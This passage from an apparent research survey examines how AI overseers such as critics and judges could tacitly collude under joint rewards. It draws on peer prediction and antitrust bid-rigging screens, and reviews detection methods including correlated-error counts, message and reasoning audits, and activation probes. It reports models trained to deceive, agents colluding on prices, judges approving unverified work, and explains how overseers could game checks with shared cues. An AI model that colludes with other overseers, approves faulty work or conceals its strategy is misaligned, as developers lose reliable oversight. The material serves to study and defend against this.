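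Changing the formula cannot fully solve this problem. The proof about easily seen cues by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, described earlier, also covers the determinant rule, because careful checking and reliance on a cue could produce the same pattern of reports. They add that participants can create a suitable cue from any description of the item, for example by hashing it (converting the text into a number by a fixed procedure). Two language models reading the same code have plenty of text they could use to form a shared cue.

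A developer can withhold credit for agreement based on cues it knows about. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores a written review by how well it helps a language model predict another review of the same paper. One version of the method gives credit only for what the review adds to a summary of the paper, such as its abstract. This version penalised reviews written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 more heavily than the version without the summary. But it removes credit only for information in the summary, so a convention based on something else would still earn credit.

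### Why borderline cases shift the standard

When overseers are rewarded simply for agreeing, and have graded evidence but must give one of two verdicts, they can gradually shift their standard for passing work. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) examines this problem for several well-known peer-prediction rules.

The determinant rule can shift the standard too. Suppose two overseers score every change, and their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. The developer wants them to reject the lowest-scoring 10%. An overseer maximises the determinant by rejecting every change that its partner is more likely than usual to reject. If the partner rejects the lowest 10%, this means rejecting the lowest 26%. The partner's best response is then to reject 37%, and the two gradually move towards rejecting half of all changes.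 Correlated agreement creates the same incentive. A rule meant to prevent blanket approval could lead overseers to reject a lot of sound work.

### Judges that adjust their verdicts without training

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the determinant rule to language models. One model, the proposer, answers questions, and three judges, each a different model with about 7 billion parameters, label the answers correct or incorrect. The determinant rule rewards the judges for how their labels relate to one another. The proposer earns a reward when most of the judges give its answer the label it was asked to aim for.

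An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the probabilities that the models assign to their answers and labels, making those with higher expected rewards more likely. The models' weights stay fixed. In the experiments, the algorithm ran for ten rounds on batches of eight tasks. The table compares the judges' majority answer after this process with two alternatives.

| Test | Strongest judge alone, before | Best of four other methods | Peer elicitation |
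|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The weaker judges improved most. On ARC-Challenge, two rose from below 60% to about 86%, while the strongest rose from 82.9% to 85.0%. This suggests much of the gain came from weaker judges moving towards the strongest one. The four other methods included one that rewards a proposer and a judge for agreeing, but none rewarded the same three judges simply for agreeing with one another. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the determinant.

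Chen and colleagues prove that honest labelling is each judge's best strategy, that each model's average reward approaches that of the best fixed policy, and that the judges' policies converge to an honest equilibrium. The convergence proof assumes that the policies stay close to a truthful one from the start, because it can't apply to every starting point when approving everything and reversing every label are also equilibria. The proofs also assume that the judges' errors are independent given the correct answer. Chen and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the models run separately, but even models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

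### Training a model on peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) do change a model's weights in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A small language model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer to the same question. The second participant's reward is the change in the logarithm of that probability. In one example, seeing a deceptive answer lowered the logarithm from −309.0 to −325.4, so the deceptive answer scored −16.4.

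The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then tried to reverse this. Four copies of Llama answered each question, one of them instructed to deceive. An expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and training pushed the deceptive model toward answers like the highest-scoring one and away from answers like the lowest-scoring one. The original model's accuracy was 50.8%.

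| Length of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after peer-prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Training with peer prediction and this tiny expert restored more accuracy than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. In separate tests that involved no training, direct judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it sees because it can't solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

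The method is less reliable with larger experts. In one comparison across several participant models, the score's correlation with correctness was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. The subject also mattered, as average scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

The theory covers a single participant that starts to deceive while the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues also varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers generally still scored better, although the results were mixed when three participants were deceptive.

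This is evidence that peer prediction can repair a model when most of its peers are honest. The recovery training used a fixed set of scored answers, so the participants never adapted to one another's rewards. They also answered questions instead of checking work, and only one in four had instructions to deceive. A group that learned a shared convention during training would be a harder test.

### When do learning agents become honest?

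An honest equilibrium is of little use if training doesn't reach it. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two agents that learn while a peer-prediction rule rewards them. It starts with a common standard for a good learner called no regret, which means that, in the long run, no single fixed strategy would have earned the agent noticeably more per round.

This standard isn't enough to ensure honesty. Feng and colleagues prove that, under any rule that bases payment on a limited number of recent reports, two no-regret agents can ignore their signals and follow a prearranged sequence of verdicts. The proof relies on the sequence being arranged before the first round, so it doesn't show that ordinary learners would find one by themselves.

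Their positive result concerns agents that choose among four strategies: reporting honestly, reversing every report, always saying 1, and always saying 0. After each round, an agent works out what each strategy would have earned and becomes more likely to use those with higher totals so far. Under correlated agreement, two such agents eventually either both report honestly or both reverse their reports.

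The constant strategies lose because their totals always stay between −1 and 1. An agent that always says 1 gains a point when its partner says 1, but loses one in the next round, when the rule compares its new report with the partner's old one. The totals for honesty and reversal always add up to 0, so one rises whenever the other falls. If one agent is honest while the other reverses its reports, both lose points until one switches. Once both are honest, honesty earns more on average, and each becomes more likely to stay honest. If both reverse their reports, reversal earns more on average, and each becomes more likely to keep reversing.

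This is much better than simple agreement, under which learners that start out mostly honest can drift into approving everything. But the proof requires each kind of agreement to be more common than either kind of disagreement. With overseers that are right 80% of the time, this holds only if between 20% and 80% of the work is faulty. When faults are rarer, the proof doesn't show what the overseers would learn.

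The agents also have no option to follow a shared cue. If they did, the total for that strategy would grow whenever both agents used it, as honesty's does, and it could grow faster. A language model has no fixed set of strategies and can base its verdict on anything in the text, so the proof doesn't rule out that it would learn to follow such a cue.

### What the developer still has to supply

These rules work best when overseers have independent evidence about the work and share few other cues. Developers can remove comments, author names and formatting before review, but overseers need to read the code itself, which will always contain other cues. The rules also need many similar tasks, to average out noise and to keep overseers from earning rewards by recognising the type of task. If one project's code is nearly always sound and another's is nearly always faulty, two overseers could earn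 high rewards by looking only at the project's name.

A small set of cases with known answers can reveal what the overseers have agreed on. If half the work is faulty, an honest overseer with 80% accuracy should get about 16 out of 20 of these cases right. One that follows an irrelevant cue should get about 10 right, and one that reverses its verdicts should get about 4. This works only if the overseers can't recognise the test cases.

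If the developer also uses known answers in the reward, the audits must again outweigh the pay for agreement. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe an audit payment that works like correlated agreement but compares the overseer with a trusted report instead of a partner. In the same example, honest checking earns 0.3 per audited case and following the cue earns 0. Two overseers that follow the cue still earn 0.5 on each unaudited case under correlated agreement, compared with 0.18 for honest ones. If the developer audits a share p of all cases, honest checking pays more only when

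0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) > 0.5(1 − p),

which means auditing more than 52% of cases. As before, a flat payment for unaudited cases would avoid this requirement.

Peer prediction may be more useful for extending a few audits to many overseers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues for grading student work, in which trusted reports keep a top layer of graders honest and peer prediction compares each lower layer with the one above. For AI overseers, this would mean auditing one judge heavily and rewarding the others according to how their verdicts relate to that judge's. Following an irrelevant cue earns no reward when the partner is honest, so the other judges would have no incentive to do it. They would still have an incentive to copy the audited judge's mistakes. Neither of the language-model experiments tested this arrangement.

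## Can antitrust tests tell collusion from honest agreement?

Two petrol stations on the same road often charge the same price. They may have agreed on it, or they may pay the same for fuel and match each other's offers. Parallel prices alone don't prove a cartel. Competition authorities can use statistical tests called screens, developed by economists, to decide where to look for stronger evidence. Developers face a similar problem with a critic and a judge that nearly always agree, because sound work, correlated errors and collusion can all produce the same verdicts.

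A record of bids may not be enough, even in principle, to tell collusion from competition. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, prove that if nothing observable about the firms or projects varies between auctions, bids that fit competition also fit a cartel of some of the bidders. An investigator can explain the same bids either way by assuming different hidden costs. Tests for collusion therefore need something observable that varies, such as a firm's distance from the building site or which rivals it faces. AI developers have an advantage over competition authorities because they can change an overseer's work, partner or reward whenever they like.

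### Prices that are too high or too steady

The simplest screen compares prices with those in a similar market where firms compete. Houde, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied firms that empty latrines in Dakar and found that prices were 40% lower in competitive areas than in areas where a trade association coordinates prices. The areas could differ in other ways, such as driving distances, so they built an auction platform and randomly varied its design. Bidders tended to choose round numbers and avoid undercutting their rivals, which is stronger evidence of collusion than the price gap alone.

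Another screen flags prices that vary unusually little. Competing sellers usually pass on changes in their costs, while a cartel may prefer a steady price that its members can easily check. But competing sellers' prices also stay steady when their costs do.

For overseers, the closest equivalent of a high price is a high approval rate. Approving 95% of code changes is a bad sign only if fewer than 95% are sound. To find out whether a joint reward raises approval, a developer could randomly assign changes to two panels, so that both get similar work, and reward one panel for agreement and the other for accuracy.

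The equivalent of a steady price is an approval rate that doesn't change with the quality of the work. If a developer secretly raises the share of faulty changes from 5% to 20%, the approval rate of an honest overseer that is right 80% of the time should fall from 77% to 68%. An overseer that approves everything stays at 100%. One that follows an irrelevant cue, such as whether the code has comments, might start with a normal approval rate, but its rate wouldn't fall either.

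### Bids that depend on who else is bidding

Bajari and Ye test two conditions that competitive bids should meet. The first is independence, which means that one firm's bid shouldn't help predict another's after the investigator accounts for all publicly observable information about costs. Cartels can violate this condition by submitting phony high bids to appear competitive, because the members decide those bids together.

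The second condition is interchangeability, which Bajari and Ye call exchangeability. A firm's bid may depend on its rivals' costs, but not on who the rivals are. Cartel members violate it if they bid less aggressively against one another than against outsiders with similar costs.

Porter and Zona earlier studied markets with known bid rigging and found that cartel members' bids were unusually closely related. According to Bajari and Ye, Porter and Zona also compared a statistical model of which firm bids lowest with a model of how all the bids rank. The same factors should explain both if every bid is serious, but may not if some losing bids are phony.

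Bajari and Ye applied their tests to 495 contracts for sealing road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas. Only two pairs among the 98 bidding firms stood out for failing at least one test. Both pairs included the largest firm, whose owner had received a prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s, so the tests had evidently found plausible suspects.

Bajari and Ye then asked two industry experts what profit margins were realistic. Competition implied margins close to the experts' estimates, while collusion by either pair implied much higher ones. Competition was therefore by far the more likely explanation, although they don't treat this as proof. A careful cartel could also pass both tests. If every firm multiplies its competitive bid by 1.1, the bids still meet both conditions, but the buyer pays 10% more.

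For overseers, independence means that one overseer's mistakes don't help predict another's, once the developer accounts for the quality and difficulty of the work. Interchangeability means that a judge's verdict doesn't depend on which critic it works with. If a judge rejects 80% of planted faults with unfamiliar critics but only 50% with its usual critic, the developer should investigate. The usual critic might just write worse reports. To rule this out, the developer should show the judge the same report under different critics' names.

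A judge that has become equally lenient with everyone would pass this test, as would the cartel that adds 10% to every bid. Cahyono's agents were partly like this, since many kept accepting unverified work from a newcomer.

### Choices that no honest agent would make

Some bids make no sense for a firm that is competing. In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) examined about 7,100 city and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan, each won by the lowest bid. In both sets, very few losing bids were just above the winning bid.

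This is suspicious because the winner could have asked for more with little risk of losing. A competing firm weighs a higher price against a lower chance of winning, so if it has chosen its best bid, raising the price by 1% must reduce its chance of winning by at least 1%. In parts of the Japanese data, a small increase would barely have changed that chance.

Firms also could have earned more by bidding less. In the city auctions, cutting a bid by 2% would have made a firm about 4.5 times as likely to win. For a firm with a 10% profit margin, the cut would have reduced profit on each contract by a fifth but multiplied expected profit by about 3.6.

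Unlike a test of independence, this screen allows for firms having related costs and knowing things about one another that the investigator doesn't. But Chassang and colleagues assume that winning one auction doesn't change a firm's later costs. They also note that firms can fail the screen without having colluded.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern reflects collusion in these auctions. Japan's competition authority implicated four groups of firms that bid in them. In three of the groups, the gap just above the winning bids disappeared after the investigations began. Firms in the fourth group initially denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

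A pattern can also disappear because firms have learned to hide it. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that firms' bids began to pass a test for bid rigging after an intervention, but other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had changed their bids to conceal it. Overseers could adapt similarly if a developer includes such a test in their training reward, because training would then favour any behaviour that passes it. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of training.

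An equivalent test for overseers would look for verdicts that no honest overseer would give. For example, a judge might approve a program after seeing it crash on a valid input. Because the judge saw the crash, a blind spot is a less likely explanation than it would be if the judge had missed a subtle bug, although the judge could still have been careless.

The screen for missing bids looks for profit that firms could have earned but didn't. A developer can't apply it directly to overseers with a fully shared reward, because overseers that approve everything already earn the maximum. To use the screen, the developer has to calculate what each verdict would have earned under a reward for accuracy.

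### Auditing one seller's regret

Competition authorities may have only one seller's records. A regret audit uses these to estimate the seller's regret, which is the extra profit it would have made by following a different pricing rule against the prices its rivals actually charged.

The audit's result depends on which alternative rules it includes. For example, two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 4 per unit, and they can charge 6, 7 or 8. In each round, one customer buys from the cheaper seller, or picks at random if the prices are equal. Both sellers charge 8 for 100 rounds and then 6 for another 100. The table gives one seller's expected profit from its actual prices and from four alternatives.

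| Price charged | Rounds when the rival charged 8 | Rounds when the rival charged 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, then 6 (actual) | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Always 8 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Always 7 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Always 6 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 7, then 6 | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Best-in-hindsight regret compares what the seller earned with what the best single price would have earned. Here it is 0, because the seller earned 300 and no fixed price would have earned more. Calibrated regret allows a different replacement for each price the seller charged. Replacing every 8 with a 7 would have earned 400, so calibrated regret is 100, or 0.5 per round.

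*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that tests whether a seller's calibrated regret is low. A seller is very likely to fail if its estimated regret is at least twice the permitted level. The paper also shows how to adapt any low-regret algorithm to produce the data the audit needs. The adapted algorithm performs slightly worse and takes slightly more time.

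The first version of the test worked only for algorithms that charge every available price at least some of the time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement by using the highest calibrated regret that fits the data. It also shows that low best-in-hindsight regret isn't enough, because a rival can manipulate an algorithm that meets only that standard into charging prices above the competitive level.

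The audit avoids the dispute about whether pricing algorithms learn to punish undercutting. It takes the rivals' prices as given, so it counts a missed chance to undercut as regret whether the seller was avoiding retaliation or had never discovered that undercutting was profitable.

But a seller can pass the test by overstating its costs. In the example, an auditor who believed that each unit cost 6 would find no regret. When the rival charged 8, charging 8 would earn an average of 1 per round, and undercutting to 7 would also earn 1. When the rival charged 6, no price would earn a profit.

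A regret audit of overseers would have to use an accuracy reward and account for the evidence each overseer had. If an overseer approves 1,000 changes and 100 of them are faulty, 900 of its verdicts are correct. Rejecting every change would have produced only 100 correct verdicts, so an audit that ignored the overseer's evidence would find no regret.

Suppose the overseer also saw the results of an automated test, which failed on 80 of the faulty changes and 20 of the sound ones. Rejecting these 100 changes would have produced 80 correct verdicts instead of 20. The overseer's regret is therefore 60, which an auditor without the test results would miss.

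### When two judges miss the same faults

A developer can also look directly for dependence between overseers. Suppose two judges review 500 planted faults and each misses 100, or 20%. If their mistakes are independent, they should have about 20 missed faults in common (20% of 20% of 500), and chance would rarely move this number by more than about nine. If they have 60 in common, their mistakes are probably not independent.

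Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relationship between joint misses, individual miss rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between the judges' mistakes:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here 0.12 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so the correlation ρ is 0.5. The second judge rejects only 40 of the 100 faults that the first missed, compared with 80 if their mistakes were independent.

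The count shows that the judges' mistakes are related, but not why. The overlap could arise entirely because some faults are harder to catch than others. If 167 of the faults are hard, and each judge independently misses 60% of those and none of the others, the two judges will have about 167 × 0.6² ≈ 60 misses in common.

Judges can also make more joint mistakes than independence predicts when nobody has rewarded them for agreeing. In Zhou's experiment on answers that had become more convincing through training, three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 predicted by independence. The correlation between pairs of judges was between 0.29 and 0.38. On code, a panel of three judges unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate predicted by independence.

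A test for excess joint misses can also overlook the most extreme failure, in which both judges approve everything. They jointly miss all 500 faults, but because each has a miss rate of 100%, we would expect 500 joint misses even if they were independent, so the test finds no excess. A developer therefore has to check the individual miss rates as well as the joint count.

### Finding the cause of the joint misses

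Comparing faults of similar difficulty is a good first follow-up. The developer can give the faults to other overseers that never had the joint reward, then group the faults by how often those overseers miss them. If the two judges in each group of faults miss the same ones only as often as independent judges would, difficulty explains the excess joint misses.

If excess agreement remains, it could still come from a blind spot the judges share rather than from collusion. Kohli estimated that the nine-model panel described earlier would have been about 94% accurate if its members had voted independently. Its actual accuracy was 72%, and differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items into finer groups. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, which may not capture what is difficult for a language model.

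In the earlier test with unfamiliar partners, if new pairs jointly miss about 20 of 500 fresh faults instead of 60, the original judges probably relied on a private convention. If the count stays near 60, the judges may share a blind spot, or training may have taught them all to approve too much.

Another test is to remove the reward. If joint misses then fall, the reward probably helped to sustain them. The reward could still have started them even if they don't fall, since Cahyono's agents often continued to accept together after their reward ended.

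Removing the joint reward after training doesn't undo its changes to a model's weights. A better comparison uses copies of the same starting models, trained for equally long with a reward for accuracy instead. If those copies jointly miss 55 of the 500 faults, compared with the original 60, the joint reward probably made little difference, whereas 28 would suggest that it probably made a large one.

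Even then, the joint reward may not have made the judges' mistakes more correlated. If each accuracy-trained copy misses 10% of the faults and the two copies miss 28 of the same faults, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.5, the same as for the jointly rewarded judges. In that case, the reward would have made each judge more lenient without changing the correlation. This could still be tacit collusion, because in the agreement game each judge gains by becoming lenient along with its partner.

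### How often do models make the same mistakes anyway?

The number of joint misses that should cause concern depends on how often models without a joint reward make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so overseers' remaining mistakes may look more like collusion as the overseers improve.

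Using models from different families reduces this problem less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on whether claims were true. They used two methods to read each model's judgement from its internal activity with a simple classifier. The table compares same-family pairs with cross-family pairs.

| Method | Correlation of errors, same family | Correlation, different families | False claims both accepted, same family | False claims both accepted, different families |
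|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both methods, correlation was lower between models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed. Individual error rates account for about half of that share, and pairing models from different families doesn't necessarily lower them. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so a developer's choice of the two models matters more than whether they come from different families.

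Models can also make the same mistakes because they rely on the same cue. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges wrongly accepted work three times as often as they wrongly rejected it. They relied much more on the agent's account of its work than on screenshots, so they often missed failures when the agent ended by claiming success. A developer could test for this by hiding the account and checking whether the judges miss fewer of the same failures.

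Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims so that exactly one was true, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If two models accept both claims, they must both have accepted the false one. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

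On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that pairs of models both accepted in their text answers were false, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. The contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. A developer could similarly ask two code reviewers whether a change preserves a program's output for a given input and, separately, whether it alters that output. This would reveal some joint failures, but it wouldn't show whether they came from collusion or correlated error.

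### Coordination that single-agent tests miss

Testing each overseer separately can also make a panel look safer than it is, because separate tests don't show how often the overseers miss the same faults. In the example with 500 planted faults, each judge misses 20%. If a change needs both judges' approval, 4% of the faults get through when the judges' mistakes are independent, and 12% get through when both miss the same 60 faults.

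*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that coordination among bidders can reduce a seller's revenue while each bidder's own record looks exactly as it would under competition. A test that uses only one bidder's record therefore flags colluders no more often than honest bidders, however much data it has.

Regret audits may also fail to tell collusion from honest agreement. Honest bidders make some choices that an auditor can't explain, so they have some regret too. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, coordination didn't raise regret above this ordinary level. They haven't proved that this holds in general, and the result depends on the unexplained choices being real departures from the best bid.

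They also looked for related behaviour in language models that nobody had told to coordinate. They gave 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts each and had the resulting 60 agents bid in an auction for 200 rounds. After accounting for everything the agents could see about each order, the average correlation was 0.053 between two agents built on the same model and 0.0001 between two built on different models.

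The same-model correlation was small, and for one developer it was negative. It fell towards zero when the researchers made the models' outputs more random. Making overseers' verdicts more random would probably also make them less correlated, but it could make each overseer less accurate.

The near-zero correlation between different models may not carry over to overseers. Xu and colleagues cite Spiro, who found correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between the forecasting errors of independently developed models. They suggest that forecasts correlate more than bids because competent forecasting models all approach the same correct answer, while an auction has no correct bid. Code review also has correct answers, so the forecasting result may be a better guide to overseers.

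Honest participants' behaviour can be so strongly correlated that it hides collusion. Xu and colleagues studied 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in which specialist firms bid to have their block of transactions added. After removing pairs of bidders that appeared to belong to the same operator, they calculated the threshold at which a screen would flag only 5% of the remaining pairs.

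The threshold was a correlation between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how Xu and colleagues removed related pairs. This is 20 to 32 times what chance variation alone would require. More data wouldn't lower it, because the bids really are related. At the lower threshold, they estimate that five colluding bidders could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue without standing out.

These firms don't bid with language models, so the auction data don't show how closely related honest overseers would be. The remaining pairs could also include undetected colluders, which would make the threshold too high. A developer can reduce this second problem by measuring ordinary dependence among models that were never jointly rewarded.

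### Counting independent decision-makers

Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to identify a conspiracy from bids alone. In the Ethereum auctions, one operator can lawfully bid under several names, and those bids can look just like collusion.

They use the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of participants' shares. On one day, 40 bidding identities had an index of 0.0655, equivalent to about 15 bidders of equal size. Grouping the identities by known operator raised the index to 0.2277, equivalent to about 4. Adding groups based on similar bidding raised it to 0.2782. This count is also imperfect, since the operator labels covered only firms that had won an auction.

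A developer usually knows which model each overseer on a panel runs on, but models with different names don't necessarily judge independently. The formula Kohli used for nine models also works for the two judges in the example. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 2 / (1 + 0.5), or about 1.3, independent judges. The developer can therefore give their agreement less weight without first deciding whether they colluded.

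## Do messages, stated reasoning or internal activity reveal collusion?

Verdicts can show that two overseers miss the same faults, but not why. Developers of AI agents can also read everything the agents write to each other and often their reasoning before each decision. For their own models, they can examine the internal activity behind each decision. Investigators of human cartels usually lack such evidence. It should reveal an explicit agreement more easily than tacit collusion, because agents that merely adapt to a shared reward may never write about doing so. Most of Cahyono's pairs, for example, started accepting unverified work without explicitly agreeing to.

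### Comparing messages with actions

Messages are worth checking because they can help agents collude. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulated auction in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. But agents may discuss colluding without doing it.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents wrote with what they did. In one setting, a team of agents discusses who should do which software task, and each agent then claims one. The team gains points for finished tasks, especially urgent ones, and loses points for costs and duplicated work. Two of the agents also have a private channel.

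The measure of actions is each agent's regret, with everyone else's choice held fixed. The pair's advantage is

advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair.

If the pair's average regret is 1 and the others' is 3, the advantage is 2. A pair can gain an advantage by chance, so the researchers compared each result with results from the same tasks without a private channel. GPT-5.4 separately rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

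The researchers ran 19 models ten times each. Adding the private channel, with no instruction to collude, raised the message score by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval included zero (−0.52 to 1.19), so the channel may have had no effect on actions. When the researchers also told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. Even then, the models with the most collusive messages were not the ones whose pairs gained most.

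Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan in text to collude, then often choose actions that don't help them. In a follow-up with one model, Kimi-K2, the agents didn't take options that were still available and better for the pair.

Some of the rise in the message score may not reflect collusion. In one example without the instruction, an agent tells its partner which task it is claiming and suggests avoiding duplicates, which could be ordinary teamwork. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that extra room from the effect of secrecy.

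A message score can't detect tacit collusion that no agent describes. The regret measure could, because it uses only actions, but the auditor must already know which agents belong to the coalition and have agents outside it to compare them with. If a proposer, a critic and a judge all gain from approval, there are no outsiders. As with regret audits of verdicts, the developer would have to score the overseers' choices against ground truth.

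### Accurate reasoning can accompany high prices

*Faithful yet Collusive* tests whether a seller's written reasoning matches its behaviour. One of its two measures, structural faithfulness, is high if the reasoning names the influences that drive prices. A language model lists the causal claims in the reasoning, such as "my rival's price affects mine", and statistical tests list which variables help predict later changes in others. If the two lists contain six different links and share three, the overlap is 0.5. The final score also counts whether the shared links point the same way.

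Intent faithfulness is high if the seller's stated attitude matches its pricing. The researchers label the seller's reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral based on its wording. They label its price competitive if it is below the rival's last price, cooperative if above, and neutral if about the same. The intent gap is 0 if each label is as common in the reasoning as in the prices, and 1 if no label appears in both.

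The table gives the results for markets with two sellers, using the same profit index as the earlier pricing experiments.

| Model | Profit index | Structural faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
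| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what drove prices and still earned more than half of the extra profit available to a monopolist. Structural faithfulness measures only whether the explanation is accurate, so a seller can score well and still behave unacceptably. For example, it can correctly write that its rival follows its price and that a price cut would hurt them both, then keep its price high.

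The study reports a rank correlation of −0.30 between profit and structural faithfulness, but the correlation calculated from the figures in the table is +0.5. With only nine models, either could be due to chance, and neither shows that inaccurate reasoning is a useful warning sign.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's low structural score may be partly due to how the test works. In an example with three sellers, its prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds. The test measures whether price changes predict other price changes, so it can detect little when prices barely move. The intent measure has a similar weakness, because it scores two sellers that match each other at the monopoly price as neutral.

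The study concludes that monitoring reasoning alone isn't enough. But it didn't test a monitor that tries to flag collusive runs, so it can't show how many such a monitor would miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated its cooperative intent and priced accordingly, which a reader could have noticed. Reasoning can therefore reveal tacit collusion when a model describes its aim, even if it never made an agreement. It reveals much less when the model has no such aim. For example, a judge that training has made lenient might accurately write that it found no bug.

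Comparing overseers' stated reasoning with their behaviour could still help. If a judge's verdict changes whenever the critic's does, but its reasoning never mentions the critic, the developer has found a mismatch that neither the verdicts nor the reasoning would show alone.

### Notes, justifications and a disclosure flag

A developer could also ask agents to report their own conduct. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez (2026) studied pairs of sellers under a regulator that could log their prices, ask for a revision or veto a price. They compared each seller's private notes, its public justification and a structured flag it could use to disclose its own conduct.

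The public justification sometimes left out strategic content that was in the notes, and the notes didn't always make the strategy clear. The flag gave the clearest signal across the three models, but none of these records was reliable. Anto and Vazquez attribute this to the agent writing each record for its own purposes, not for an auditor.

The notes could also mislead a reader about why a price changed. In its notes, GPT-5.4 mini described the regulator's cap as a limit to price just below, while Claude Sonnet 4 described it as something the seller had discovered about the market for itself. A disclosure flag could similarly mislead a reader about tacit collusion, because even an overseer that is asked directly can report a habit of approving too much only if it can recognise that habit in its own work.

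### Reading a model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. It typically multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, with weights chosen to separate two sets of labelled examples. A probe for collusion gives high scores to activations that resemble those of known colluders.

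Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, extended this method to groups. They trained probes on committees of four agents. In some committees, two members had instructions to steer the vote secretly. They then used several methods to detect collusion. One takes the highest of the four agents' probe scores. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 3.1, 2.7, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.9 − 0.3 = 2.6. A third measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores.

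For each of four open models, the best detection method reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on a card game in which one player secretly signalled to another. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, asked to look for suspicious behaviour in the same game, flagged every run, including the honest ones.

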